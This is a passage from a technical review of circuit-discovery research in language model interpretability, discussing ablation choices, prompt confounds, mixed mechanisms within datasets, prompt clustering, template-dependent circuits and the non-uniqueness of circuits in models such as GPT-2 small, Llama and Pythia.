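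Later work suggests that a better replacement value does not make up for components missing from a circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Optimal ablation brought some circuits closer to the model's behavior on Docstring, a task about Python documentation, but large gaps remained on IOI.

Whether a finding holds can depend on the value that replaces an ablated activation. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with zero, mean, resampled and random Gaussian values. With all four, their two-stage ablation ranked a backup above another head in 94–97% of comparisons, compared with 60–75% for ordinary single ablation. By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits worked slightly better on the group of prompts they came from, but only with resampled activations. The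 advantage was not statistically significant under mean ablation in any model. It also disappeared under zero ablation, but this is weaker evidence because accuracy collapsed almost completely in the larger models.

### Designing prompts to limit confounding

Minimal pairs, like those in the three standard tasks, change one word and hold the rest of the sentence constant, but that change can still alter several properties at once. Replacing "keys" with "key" changes the noun's number, but also its spelling and its frequency in ordinary text. Alam makes the same point about pairs that differ only in a word for a social group, where a measure of bias is almost inseparable from the presence of that word.

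Matching makes groups of prompts alike in properties that might interfere, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for token frequency and length, but it only works for properties that someone has measured. Wang and colleagues used a matched control when they tried to mislead GPT-2 small by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to an IOI prompt whose correct answer was "Mary". The addition raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Because it also made the prompt longer, they tested prompts in which the extra sentence repeated the subject's name instead. The error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause.

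Crossed designs separate properties that would otherwise vary together, but the number of prompts they need grows quickly with the number of properties. Five properties with two values each give 32 combinations, or 640 prompts at 20 per combination. Some combinations may be impossible. Under Alam's labelling rule, for instance, an answer that names no group cannot count as unfair.

Held-out templates test whether an effect extends beyond the sentence frames in which a researcher found it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, recommends also using control patches of unrelated activations, which show how much any intervention changes the output. But new templates help only if they break the old association. If they all join the two names with "and", a circuit can pass the test while name order and the word "and" remain confounded.

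## Several mechanisms within one dataset

A component's effect can depend on a property of the prompt, such as the order of the names in IOI. The same property may also determine which components the model uses, so that it solves some prompts in a dataset with one set of components and the rest with another. The standard pipeline would still average all the scores and return a single circuit.

### What averaging assumes

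Suppose the prompts fall into K groups that the model processes differently. If group k makes up a share πₖ of the population, and an edge has a mean effect of μₖ(e) within that group, the estimand is

μ(e) = Σₖ πₖ μₖ(e)

This number describes a typical prompt only if the edge has about the same effect in every group. Otherwise it depends on each group's share of the prompts, which often reflects only how many prompts the researcher generated from each template.

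The invented figures below show how much the metric falls when a researcher corrupts each edge. For simplicity, the effects are additive and there are no other edges.

| Edge | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mean with equal groups | Mean with 90% in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

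With equal groups, a circuit of four edges consists of A, B, C and D. It recovers 1.2 of the 1.3 units on every prompt, a faithfulness of 0.92, although A and B have no effect on the prompts where C and D matter. With 90% of the prompts in group 1, a circuit of three edges consists of A, B and E. It recovers everything in group 1 and almost nothing in group 2, but its faithfulness over the whole dataset is 0.91.

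Both circuits would pass the faithfulness threshold of 0.85 that Hanna and colleagues used, even though the first merges two mechanisms and the second misses one of them. Faithfulness can be high in either case because it measures whether the selected edges are enough to reproduce the behaviour on average.

### Mixing two tasks on purpose

To see whether this happens in real models, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built datasets that they knew to be mixed. They combined prompts from two of four tasks:

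- IOI
- arithmetic, such as "10 + 50 ="
- entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box
- sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names

Each discovery dataset had 600 prompts. The team ran EAP-IG, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts from each task. The table gives the faithfulness of three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

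| Circuit found on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit matches the arithmetic circuit on arithmetic and outperforms the entity-binding circuit on entity binding. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

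The edges suggest otherwise. Of those in the mixed circuit, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity-binding one, and 2% in neither. The circuits are about the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only around 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, and leaving out the other 57% did not lower its faithfulness on arithmetic. The 5% budget was evidently large enough for two mechanisms, since it allows some 50,000 edges in a model with about a million. With a tighter budget, edges needed for one mechanism might have displaced edges needed for the other.

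Rai and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. When single-task circuits were tested on the other task, 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30. The other seven were higher, so some task pairs were less distinct than arithmetic and entity binding. In Llama, for example, the sequence-completion circuit scored 0.55 on arithmetic.

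Exact patching gave a similar result in the one case where it was feasible, IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small. The mixed circuit scored 0.84 and 0.46 on the two tasks, while the single-task circuits scored −0.15 and 0.14 on each other's tasks. With EAP-IG on the same pair, IOI needed to make up only 30% of the prompts for the mixed circuit to reach 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated IOI circuit.

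However, mixing does not always occur. With plain EAP, the mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding in Llama scored 0.71 on arithmetic but 0.08 on entity binding, so it had largely captured arithmetic alone. Testing each task separately would have exposed this problem, but it would not show that a circuit is mixed if the circuit works on both tasks.

### Variants of a single task

Researchers rarely mix arithmetic with entity binding by accident, but they often mix sentence forms within a task. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing one aspect at a time. Some variants of IOI reversed the order of the names, added a third person or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". Eight variants of entity binding listed eight objects in boxes and differed only in the position of the object the question was about.

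For each pair of variants i and j, the team found a circuit on each and tested both on the same held-out prompts. The shortfall of circuit i on variant j is

Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

where f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on dataset D. A small shortfall could arise by chance, so they estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two bootstrap samples from its 200 test prompts, measured the variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile. A transfer counted as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness.

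| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals cover 136 pairs in three models. Nearly three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the overall proportions are weak evidence about tasks in general. Every sequence-completion pair transferred in both directions, and no arithmetic pair failed in both directions.

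A one-way transfer can mean that one mechanism includes the other, that the two partly overlap, or that one of the circuits is poor. The test compares each circuit with the target variant's own circuit, so it is easy to pass when that circuit is weak. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for lists of three objects had a faithfulness of only 0.41 on its own variant. All six circuits for other list lengths beat it on lists of three, while it fell at least 26 points short of each of those circuits on their own lengths. All six pairs therefore count as one-way, although a single bad circuit is enough to explain them.

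Sometimes two circuits are each faithful on the questions they were found on, but only one also works on the other's questions. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.80 on those questions. It scored 0.27 on questions about the last object, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on those questions. The last-object circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first object. Circuits also overlapped less when the objects were further apart, with a Jaccard index of 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and last.

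The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence for distinct mechanisms, because a single weak circuit cannot produce them. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Pair of variants | Larger shortfall | Smaller shortfall | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI, names and letters | 27.0 | 12.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama | IOI, names and letters | 14.2 | 10.1 | 3.2 |
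| Qwen | IOI, names and letters | 26.9 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Llama | IOI, third person and filler sentence | 24.2 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Llama | Entity binding, objects 1 and 8 | 39.0 | 18.1 | 12.2 |
| Qwen | Entity binding, objects 3 and 8 | 53.8 | 12.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen | Entity binding, objects 4 and 8 | 30.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Three of the smaller shortfalls exceed the floor by two points or less. The floor is also too low, because the team resampled the test prompts but kept the circuit fixed. A new discovery dataset would have given a somewhat different circuit even for the same variant. When the team split one variant's prompts into halves and found a circuit on each, the two circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.58. To include this source of error in the floor, one could find two circuits on separate samples of a variant and compare their scores on the same test prompts. The other four pairs have larger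 margins, so their shortfalls would be more likely to still exceed the floor.

We can't determine what the mechanisms do, even from the clearest failures. In the letter version of IOI, the prompt ends with "to Person" instead of "to", so the model predicts a letter after a different final word. The result appears in all three models, but we can't tell how much of it comes from replacing names with letters and how much from the new ending.

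Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. The first two medians are only slightly below the 0.58 for two halves of a single variant. Llama's sequence-completion circuits transferred both ways even with an index as low as 0.40.

### Clustering prompts by their scores

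The researchers chose the variants in these tests, but in an ordinary dataset nobody knows in advance which prompts belong together. Rai and colleagues propose an algorithm that groups prompts by their edge scores before finding any circuits.

1. It computes a score for every edge on each prompt separately, which gives one long list of scores per prompt.
2. For each prompt, it marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. Each list becomes a string of ones and zeros, so prompts with large effects do not dominate.
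3. It compresses these strings to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. It applies k-means, an algorithm that divides the prompts into K clusters so that each prompt lies close to the centre of its own.
5. It runs ordinary circuit discovery on each cluster.

The researcher has to supply K or choose it by a rule. The team used the gap statistic, which compares the clusters with those that k-means finds in structureless data. If W(K) is the total spread of the prompts around their cluster centres, then

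Gap(K) = average of log W(K) over random datasets − log W(K) in the real data

The random datasets consist of points scattered evenly over the same range. Spread always falls as K increases, even in random data, so the statistic compares the drop in the real data with the drop expected if there were no real groups. The rule picks the smallest K at which one more cluster brings no clear improvement.

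K-means will return K clusters from any data, so the results need a control. The team divided the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes and found a circuit for each group. If the clusters are real, their circuits should each work on different prompts. Random groups all contain the same mixture of prompts, so their circuits should work about equally well on all of them.

On mixtures of whole tasks, the method produced only single-task clusters in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the algorithm selected seven clusters, four of IOI prompts and three of sequence-completion prompts. The sequence-completion circuits worked on held-out sequences and scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits showed the reverse pattern. Circuits from random groups of prompts showed no such division.

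Within tasks, the gap statistic split the data too finely, typically choosing about ten clusters where there were only two or three variants. The team therefore set K to the true number of variants, which a researcher with an unlabelled dataset would not know. These results show what the method can recover when given the right number, but how to choose that number remains unsolved.

With K fixed, the algorithm separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. Every IOI prompt and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with about 50% under random assignment. Different circuits clearly worked on different variants in only four of the seven pairs, and a fifth showed a weaker, lopsided pattern. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two of the seven.

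For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random division. The clusters did not separate entity-binding prompts with commas from those with full stops at all, and in Qwen every sequence-completion cluster contained all three pattern lengths in similar proportions. If those variants share a mechanism, not separating them was correct. But many one-way pairs should have differed, so the method seems to miss real differences, or the transfer test overstated them.

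Clusters can also separate prompts that a single circuit could handle. Llama's sums of two and three numbers fell into entirely separate clusters, although in the transfer test the circuits found on each kind of sum had scored the same on both. However, the circuit found on the two-number cluster worked only on two-number sums. The cluster circuits came from a different and smaller sample, so this may be another sign that sampling the discovery prompts can change the outcome of a transfer test.

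Splitting a dataset increases sampling error. If 600 prompts form seven equal clusters, the researcher estimates each circuit from about 86 prompts, and the standard error of each average grows by a factor of √7, or about 2.6, for the same variance. Lower variance within clusters would offset some of this increase. If the groups are not real, the researcher gets seven noisier estimates of the same circuit, and their differences could easily be mistaken for seven mechanisms. Rai and colleagues therefore treat clusters as hypotheses to test on held-out prompts.

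### Tracing one prompt with ACC++

All the circuits above depend on patching or approximations to it, which require choosing a corrupted prompt. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) avoids that choice by using a method called ACC++ (from "attention-causal communication"). ACC++ traces a circuit for one prompt from a single run of the model by identifying why each attention head attended where it did.

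Before any scaling, a head's score for attending from position t to position j is a product of the two residual streams and a fixed matrix Ω, which combines the head's query and key weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into separate channels:

score = xₜᵀ Ω xⱼ = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ·xₜ)(vₖ·xⱼ)

Each channel k has a strength σₖ and two directions, uₖ and vₖ. It raises the score when the stream at t contains uₖ and the stream at j contains vₖ. Because each stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, the method can measure how much one component contributed through one channel. Such a contribution is called a signal.

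1. ACC++ starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the correct answer.
2. For each attention head among them, it lists the candidate signals at both positions.
3. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal contributed to the final attention weight, taking into account that all positions compete for a total weight of 1.
4. It removes the signals in order of importance until the attention weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit.
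5. It repeats the procedure for the heads that sent those signals, and works backwards until no attention head remains to be explained.

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a name. Removing the most important signal lowers the weight to 0.5, and removing the next lowers it to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the circuit includes both signals, but with a threshold of 0.6 it includes only the first. Franco and colleagues set the threshold by a rule of thumb for each model and dataset, and they acknowledge that a principled rule is still missing. The trace also stops at MLP blocks, so it can record that a block sent a signal but not what caused the block to send it.

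### Families of IOI prompts

Franco and colleagues built a set of 3,000 IOI prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced every prompt the model answered correctly and compared the circuits by the signals they contained. They then merged the most similar circuits step by step into larger groups.

GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into one group for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, and the wording made little difference within each. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the circuits formed many small groups based on wording, and name order mattered much less. Templates that cover the main differences between circuits in one model may therefore miss those in another.

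The first version of the paper also included Gemma-2 2B, where neither property explained the groups well. Circuits from the same template differed almost as much as circuits from the whole dataset. That version concluded that none of the three models had a single circuit for IOI. A later version describes circuits as sensitive to prompt structure. This weaker claim fits the evidence better, because circuits for two prompts can differ in many signals and still share most of their components.

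To compare the groups, the team represented each one by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in its group. In GPT-2 small, many heads received the same signals in both representative circuits. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers, was an exception. It copied the correct name in both circuits, but the signals that directed it to that name pointed in partly opposite directions.

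In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. Another head wrote a matching signal at the final "to", and the name mover attended to "Kelly" because the two signals matched. In ABBA prompts the correct name comes first, so the name mover could not use this cue and relied on more general cues about parallel structure. This agrees with Kissane and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small uses the position of a name relative to "and".

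A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals by looking for a pattern in texts where each signal was strong. For the "second item" signal, these texts included program code in which "y" follows "x" or "2" follows "1". Franco and colleagues call such descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive.

The families looked less distinct when the team compared circuits by their components or edges alone, without the channels. Rai and colleagues, who worked at the level of edges, also found that GPT-2 small's IOI prompts clustered roughly by name order. But their BABA circuit had a faithfulness of 0.55 on ABBA prompts, almost as high as the ABBA circuit's 0.59. The ABBA circuit did much worse than the BABA circuit on BABA prompts, with 0.52 against 0.85. The two families seem to differ more in what some heads communicate than in which edges the model needs.

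A multilingual version of the task gave similar results. In mGPT, a model trained on many languages, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by template and then by language. More closely related languages also had more similar circuits. The distance between two languages' circuits had a correlation of 0.83 with their difference in syntax, though this figure comes from only six pairs of languages.

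### Templates and sparse models

Wu and colleagues studied the same question with CEAP, their more stable scoring method. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, drawn from several templates of one task, and computed the Jaccard index between every pair of circuits. They chose the circuit size so that the average faithfulness error over the prompts was below 0.2.

For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two clearly separated groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Templates also affected circuits in IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M. Sentence form thus affects the circuits researchers find with two independent methods, one based on gradients between paired prompts and the other on attention within a single prompt.

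Wu and colleagues regard this as a defect of the models. People can handle all the prompts of such a task with one procedure, for example by listing the names in an IOI sentence and removing the one that occurs twice. On this view, a model that uses separate circuits for separate templates has learned redundant algorithms and compressed its training data poorly. The argument assumes that circuits with different edges implement different algorithms, but two sets of components might carry out the same steps.

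They then asked whether sparse models, which are trained to have many weights equal to zero, would need less circuitry. Earlier work had found that such models have smaller circuits. One possible reason is that sparsity leaves too few weights for duplicate circuits, so the model merges its circuits for different templates. They tested this on two tasks from computer code, choosing between single and double quotation marks and choosing between "else" and "elif".

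The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates rose substantially as the number of nonzero weights fell, which would fit merging. But overlap between the two tasks also rose, to a level comparable to the overlap between templates of the quotation-mark task. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have reused the same neurons for unrelated purposes because fewer were available.

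Chance could also explain some of the increase. Two random circuits of 50 edges have an expected index of about 0.03 in a graph of 1,000 edges, but 0.14 in a graph of 200. If zeroing weights removes connections faster than it shrinks the circuits, overlap will rise even without any merging. Distinguishing merging from these alternatives would require comparing the overlap between templates with both the chance level and the overlap between tasks at each level of sparsity. Wu and colleagues do not settle on an explanation.

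### Whether a complete task circuit is attainable

From these results, Wu and colleagues conclude that identifying a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because there is no limit to the number of templates and each may trigger a different circuit. They add that researchers therefore cannot predict how changing a model's behaviour through a task circuit will affect it on an unfamiliar template. In one case, a circuit taken from one prompt and used to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs on another prompt.

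An unlimited number of templates does not require an unlimited number of circuits. The team's own subject-verb agreement templates formed only two main groups in GPT-2 small, and Franco and colleagues found that the 15 wordings of IOI made little difference in the same model. The important quantity is how often a new template brings a new mechanism, which researchers can estimate.

A standard tool for this is the Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed. If templates are a random sample from some population, the probability that the next one belongs to an unseen group is about

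number of groups seen exactly once / number of templates sampled

Suppose 20 templates fall into five groups, and two of those groups contain a single template. The estimate is 2/20, so about one new template in ten would use a mechanism not yet seen. If 100 templates still gave five groups, each with several members, the estimate would be zero, and five circuits would probably cover nearly all the population. If new groups kept appearing at the same rate, the pessimistic conclusion would be justified for that task. None of these experiments used a random sample of templates, so we cannot infer from them which case is typical.

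The answer also depends on what "comprehensive" means. A circuit sufficient for every template must exist, because the full model is one. The mixing experiment suggests that fairly small circuits can cover more than one mechanism. But as a circuit covers more mechanisms, it becomes less useful as an explanation, because it no longer shows which edges work together on a given prompt. Several small circuits with a rule for when each applies would explain more, but researchers don't yet have such a rule.

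Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit in the model. This would make the single-circuit assumption true by definition, but the difficulty would then be deciding when two circuits are the same. The index is 0.58 for two samples of one variant and 0.40 for circuits that transfer both ways, so there is no obvious cut-off between "same" and "different". Transfer tests are a better criterion for most purposes, though they also need a cut-off.

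### Why paraphrased datasets gave similar circuits

Méloux and colleagues found a mean Jaccard index of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased datasets, which may seem surprisingly high if templates trigger different circuits. Wu and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, but the average does not support that claim.

One reason is that Méloux and colleagues found one circuit for each paraphrased dataset, averaging over its prompts, while Wu's team found one for each prompt. If half the prompts in a dataset use edges A and B and the other half use C and D, the averaged circuit contains all four edges. A reworded dataset with the same even mixture has the same averaged circuit, so the index between the two datasets' circuits is 1, even though the index between the circuits of two prompts from different halves is 0.

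The tasks also differed. The average of 0.799 excludes subject-verb agreement, the task on which GPT-2 small's circuits for the two groups of templates shared almost no edges. It also excludes GPT-2 small on greater-than, so GPT-2 small on IOI is the only combination of model and task that both studies tested in this way. The kind of paraphrase could determine the result there. ACC++ circuits in that model depended on name order and hardly at all on wording, so a paraphrase that kept the names in the same order would probably change the circuit little.

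The figure of 0.799 is therefore good evidence that an averaged circuit can survive rewording, but not that every prompt in the dataset uses that circuit. To test whether every prompt does, a researcher would have to find a circuit on one sentence form and evaluate it separately on each of the others.

### Stability as a sign of generalisation

Most of this research treats variation between prompts as an obstacle to finding a circuit, but *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) treats it as information about the model. The paper defines circuit stability as how consistently a model applies the same circuit across the inputs of a task, and uses three case studies to argue that stability can predict aspects of how the model generalises.

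The idea is plausible because a model that adds short and long numbers with the same circuit may have learned a general procedure, which should also work on numbers of other lengths. If it instead uses a separate circuit for each length, it may have learned each case on its own and would have no procedure for a length it has never seen.

But a model can also be consistently wrong. A model that always answered IOI prompts with the second name mentioned might use one circuit for every prompt, and it would be right on all BABA prompts and wrong on all ABBA prompts. Stability could predict good generalisation only if the shared procedure is correct for the new inputs.

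Sampling error also affects measured stability. The index of 0.58 between halves of one variant would look like instability, even though both halves contained the same kind of prompt. A fair comparison between models would first measure how much circuits differ between samples of the same kind of input, then count only the additional difference between different kinds. Otherwise, a model with noisier effect scores could appear to generalise worse because its circuits are harder to estimate.

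## Different circuits that do the same computation

Two runs of a discovery method may return different circuits because they used too few prompts, or because their prompts engage different mechanisms. The model may also contain several subgraphs that perform the task equally well, in which case neither circuit is wrong. Collecting more prompts reliably resolves the disagreement only when it comes from having too few.

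| Reason for the difference | Effect of more prompts | Result when each circuit runs on the other's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Too few prompts | The circuits become more alike | Usually works |
| Different mechanisms | The difference remains if the runs use different kinds of prompt | Fails in at least one direction |
| Several equally good circuits | The difference can remain | Works |

Suppose that either of two edges, A and B, can carry the answer to the output. ACDC tests edges one at a time. If it tests A first, removing A doesn't hurt performance, so it drops A and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Using more prompts doesn't remove this dependence on order. Testing the edges in a fixed order would give the same circuit every time, but the other circuit would still work just as well.

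Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. If we can observe only that a + b = 5, we can't determine whether a is 2 or 3, no matter how much data we collect.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks so small that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify both an algorithm and where in the network it runs.

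The first step was to find where the network computes XOR. Of all its subnetworks, 85 computed XOR with perfect accuracy. The second step was to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, and a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation.

They also searched in the opposite order, starting from two algorithms for XOR:

- (A OR B) AND (A NAND B)
- (NOT A AND B) OR (A AND NOT B)

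The algorithms give the same answers but compute different intermediate values.

| A | B | A OR B | A NAND B | NOT A AND B | A AND NOT B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An interchange intervention tests whether some neurons hold an intermediate value by patching in their activations from another input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings of the algorithms onto neurons that passed this test perfectly, with several for each algorithm.

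The candidate explanations in the experiment covered the same behaviour, in the same kind of terms, and were judged by the same standard. The experiment therefore largely avoids the objection that two explanations can both be right if they answer different questions or describe the network at different levels of detail. The counts are less informative about how much the explanations differ, because two of the 85 circuits might differ by a single connection.

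Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. Finding out which algorithm the network runs would require stricter criteria, or several independent ones.

### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They required each circuit to work with every other edge set to zero, and call a circuit that does so a sheaf. Their search gives each edge a probability of being kept and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent to minimise

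L = L(fidelity) + λₛ L(sparsity) + λ_c L(completeness) + λₒ L(overlap)

The first three terms favour circuits that do the task, have few edges, and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task without them. The last term is new. If R is the set of edges in a circuit found earlier, pₑ is the probability of keeping edge e, and the model has |E| edges,

L(overlap) = (1/|E|) Σ pₑ, summed over the edges in R

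The search therefore penalizes reusing edges. On IOI, it produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both ranked the correct name higher on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041, while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, mostly tests of English grammar, pairs of circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.05 to 0.11 and accuracies of at least 91%.

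The penalty was not the main cause of the variation. When Chen and colleagues ran the search without it 20 times from random starting points, the IOI circuits averaged 987 edges, and only 20 edges appeared in every circuit. With the penalty, the number of shared edges fell to 11.

Circuits from other methods also varied. ACDC found a different IOI circuit when it tested the heads within a layer in a different order, though about half of the average circuit's edges appeared in every run. EAP circuits changed when only the names in the prompts changed, but this could be sampling error.

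Chen and colleagues conclude that a task need not have a unique mechanism, or even a small set of indispensable components. The evidence is fairly strong for the first claim but weaker for the second. We would expect 20 random circuits of this size to share no edges, but these 20 shared 11. Those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy, so the circuits may differ mostly in edges that add little accuracy.

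### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues searched within those 11 edges and found a three-edge chain that reached 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

The chain probably works by a shortcut. The head's query and key receive no information about the prompt, so it attends equally to every position. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as one that lowers the logits of the names it attends to. It would lower the repeated name's logit more, because that name occurs twice, leaving the other name with the higher logit. In the full model, several heads instead detect the repeated name and steer the name movers' attention away from it. A small circuit can thus perform well without showing how the model normally does the task.

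To test whether the chain was necessary, the team removed its edges from the circuits they had already found, and average accuracy fell to 52.3%. A search that excluded all three edges found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. It succeeded only when it handled ABBA and BABA prompts separately. That task is easier because the correct name always comes first in ABBA prompts and second in BABA prompts, so a circuit can succeed without detecting the repetition.

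The team also found that removing any one of the edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This result is hard to interpret because removing one edge already breaks the chain. It also seems to conflict with Hanna and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small can do little without the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

### Whether the model uses all of these circuits

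Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally, unlike the backup heads that take over after damage.

The paper's own figures give some reason for doubt. Removing the smaller IOI circuit from the full model cut accuracy to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the larger circuit fails when the rest of the model is also running. Each circuit passed its test with about 96% of the model's edges set to zero, so passing doesn't establish what the circuit does in the intact model.

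Fewer circuits are acceptable when the test is stricter. With Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.064 when the method optimised only for the task of choosing between two names. The index rose to 0.340 when the circuit also had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, which fewer subgraphs can do.

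Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that we should expect many circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, a circuit's output is the sum over its edges. Forty edges have about a trillion subsets. If their sums fall between 0 and 100 and differences below 0.01 don't matter, there are only 10,000 distinguishable sums, so each corresponds to about 100 million subsets on average. Two circuits with nearly equal sums will make the same prediction as long as the winning token is far enough ahead.

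The proof assumes that removing some edges does not change what the others contribute, and it leaves out layer normalisation. Self-repair and changing attention weights violate this assumption in real models, so the theorem makes the result plausible but does not prove it for GPT-2 small.

Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms, and even high overlap can be weak evidence that they use the same one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared EAP-IG circuits for different tasks in Gemma-2 models. When the circuits were made of heads and MLP blocks, their overlap indices ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. When the circuits were made of neurons, the index was at most 0.19 for all but one pair of tasks.

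### Circuits for rare and common words

In the IOI experiments, the task stayed the same and the search varied. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead varied how common the input words were and asked whether the model processes rare and common words with different circuits.

The main task is copying. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the repeated five. The rule is the same for all words, so word frequency can vary without changing the task.

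They counted how often each word occurs in the training data of the Pythia models and sorted the words into four bands, from low to very high frequency. From each band they took 703 lowercase words, with the same distribution of word lengths in every band. A fifth condition mixed the bands according to natural frequency. They ran ACDC on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three independently generated datasets (draws) for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

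| Model | Prompts per circuit | Jaccard index, same condition | Jaccard index, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 256 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 96 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

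Circuits from the same condition were slightly more alike than circuits from different conditions, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. Word frequency therefore affected which edges ACDC selected, but the effect was small compared with the variation between draws from a single band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band.

This variation had little effect on performance. A circuit was about as accurate on another draw from its own band as on its own draw, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017, and it lost only a few points on other conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation because the circuits look specialised but do nearly the same job.

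Some of the disagreement may still be sampling error. The largest model had the least consistent circuits, but memory limits restricted ACDC to 64 prompts per circuit in that model, compared with 256 in the smallest. Running ACDC on the same model with more and more prompts would show how much of the disagreement remains.

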